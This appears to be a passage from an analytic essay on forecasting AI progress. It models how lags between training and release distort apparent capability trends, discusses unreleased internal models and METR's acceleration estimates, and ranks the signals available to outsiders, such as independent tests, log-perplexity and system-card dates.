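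Suppose capability grows at a steady rate r, measured by when developers finish training their models. A model released at time t finished training at t − L, where L is the lag, so its capability is r(t − L) plus a constant. The slope of the line on a chart of release dates is therefore

apparent rate = r × (1 − dL/dt)

where dL/dt is how fast the lag is changing. A constant lag moves the whole line to the right but doesn't change its slope.

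If the true rate is 15 index points a year and the lag falls from seven months to one over three years, dL/dt is −6/36 and the apparent rate is 17.5 points a year, which is 17% too high. If the lag instead rises from one month to four over six months, dL/dt is 3/6 and the apparent rate is 7.5 points a year, half the true rate. The same change in the lag distorts the rate more over a shorter period because dL/dt is larger in magnitude.

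For OpenAI's whole record since GPT-4, the distortion is probably small. OpenAI's score rose 41.2 points in the 1,269 days from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, or 11.9 points a year. If the lag had fallen from seven months to one over that period, the models would have been six months further apart than their release dates were, and the true rate would be 10.4 points a year. The documented lags are too inconsistent to show whether the lag fell that far.

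The formula can also show when a shrinking lag is not enough to explain an apparent speedup. If the lag had been steady until April 2024 and then fallen from seven months to zero over the next two years, progress would have seemed 29% faster, well short of the 90% that Epoch AI measured. A shrinking lag can't explain the sevenfold steepening in OpenAI's log-perplexity either, since the lag would have had to shrink by about six months every month.

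For the near future, a rising lag is the bigger concern. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, and OpenAI went through an extra version between GPT-6 Astra and its successor. If more companies hold models back for longer, charts of public models will flatten for a while even if research continues at the same speed. A forecaster who extended the flatter line would predict too little progress, because the old slope would return once the lag stopped rising.

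### Models that never reach the chart

Tighter safety rules could look like a technical slowdown, because a cancelled model has no release date. Suppose a company finishes one model at the start of the year and another every three months, with scores of 150, 154, 158, 162 and 166. If it withholds the last two as too dangerous, outsiders see a gain of 8 points over the year, when the actual gain was 16.

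Weak models are also missing from the charts, which makes development look more reliable than it is. Their absence doesn't necessarily distort the annual rate, because the months a developer spent on a failed model still appear as a longer gap before its next release. If a developer attempts six models in two years, and two fail while the other four each add 4 points, the chart correctly shows 8 points a year. But someone who sees only the four successes may think the next model is nearly certain to succeed, although a third of the attempts failed.

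METR's study of Anthropic suggests how much unreleased models can affect estimates of progress. METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out an explanation that public models alone could support, that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and the underlying pace stayed the same. By his account, adding the newest internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

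The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is too small compared with METR's range to settle the matter. The public version also redacts Anthropic's material, and METR may have withheld some of its key findings at Anthropic's request, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

Adding internal models to a chart can also create a new distortion. Raschka calls the dates on OpenAI's chart "release or evaluation" dates, which implies that the internal model is dated to when OpenAI tested it. With a four-month release lag and METR's fitted rate for 2026, an internal model would appear about 0.05 below the trend in public models because of its date alone, which is more than the whole improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Cotra and Denain avoided the problem by leaving the internal model out of their fit.

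*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, dates its main milestones by what the leading company has internally. The public gets some of the models later, in smaller versions. Anyone comparing real events with the scenario has to use internal models too, or real progress will seem to be behind the scenario by the length of the release lag. Mowshowitz does use them, and puts the acceleration METR found several months ahead of the scenario.

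### Which signals to trust

The next table ranks the signals available to outsiders by how well they distinguish a model's ability from other factors that affect its release. The ranking is a judgement, and the signals in the middle differ little on this measure.

| Signal | What it can show | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | What a model can do on fixed tasks | Noise, choice of tasks, computing allowed |
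| Base-model measures | How good the pretraining was | Test text, tokenizer; leaves out post-training |
| Dates in system cards | When a model existed or staff began using it | The developer decides what to publish |
| General availability | The latest date by which the ability existed | Chips, safeguards, review, rivals' launches |
| Prices | A rough idea of size and serving cost | Competition, margins, promotions |
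| Announced dates | What the developer plans or hopes | All of the above, and marketing |

Independent tests rank first because the tester gives every model the same tasks, whatever its name, price or release date. They can still be very imprecise. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the range of uncertainty ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress, so a forecaster couldn't use the estimate to tell whether a model that arrived three months late was also three months behind.

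Lee adds that most such tests use self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. Ordinary work often involves other people and changing goals. A test can therefore rank two models correctly but still be poor at predicting how much either will change a workplace.

Base-model measures come second because chip shortages, prices and refusals don't affect them, and a developer can publish them for models it hasn't released. They also allow testable forecasts. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Public models would enter that range between April and June 2027 at METR's rate for 2026, but not until 2029 or 2030 at the pre-2026 rate.

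If developers agree to follow the limits Pachocki proposes until they can monitor their models better, log-perplexity may stop falling because of the agreement. A forecaster who didn't know about it could easily mistake the plateau for the ceiling that people thought they saw in 2024.

Dates in system cards help forecasters correct the other signals, though they don't indicate how good a model is. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave the day staff began using the model widely. If every developer did this, forecasters could estimate the lag L and how it changes, instead of assuming it is constant.

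General availability ranks above prices because it shows that the developer could build a model at least that capable by that date, whereas a developer can change a price overnight without changing the model. Announced dates rank last because a developer can announce one for a model it hasn't finished training, though they are useful for guessing when a model will arrive, especially a week or two ahead.

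Once a good test is available, a delay adds little information. Suppose the forecaster who started at 30% sees a poor result from an independent test, and that result is nine times as likely for a weak model as for any other. The chance that the model is weak rises to 79% without the delay and 85% with it.
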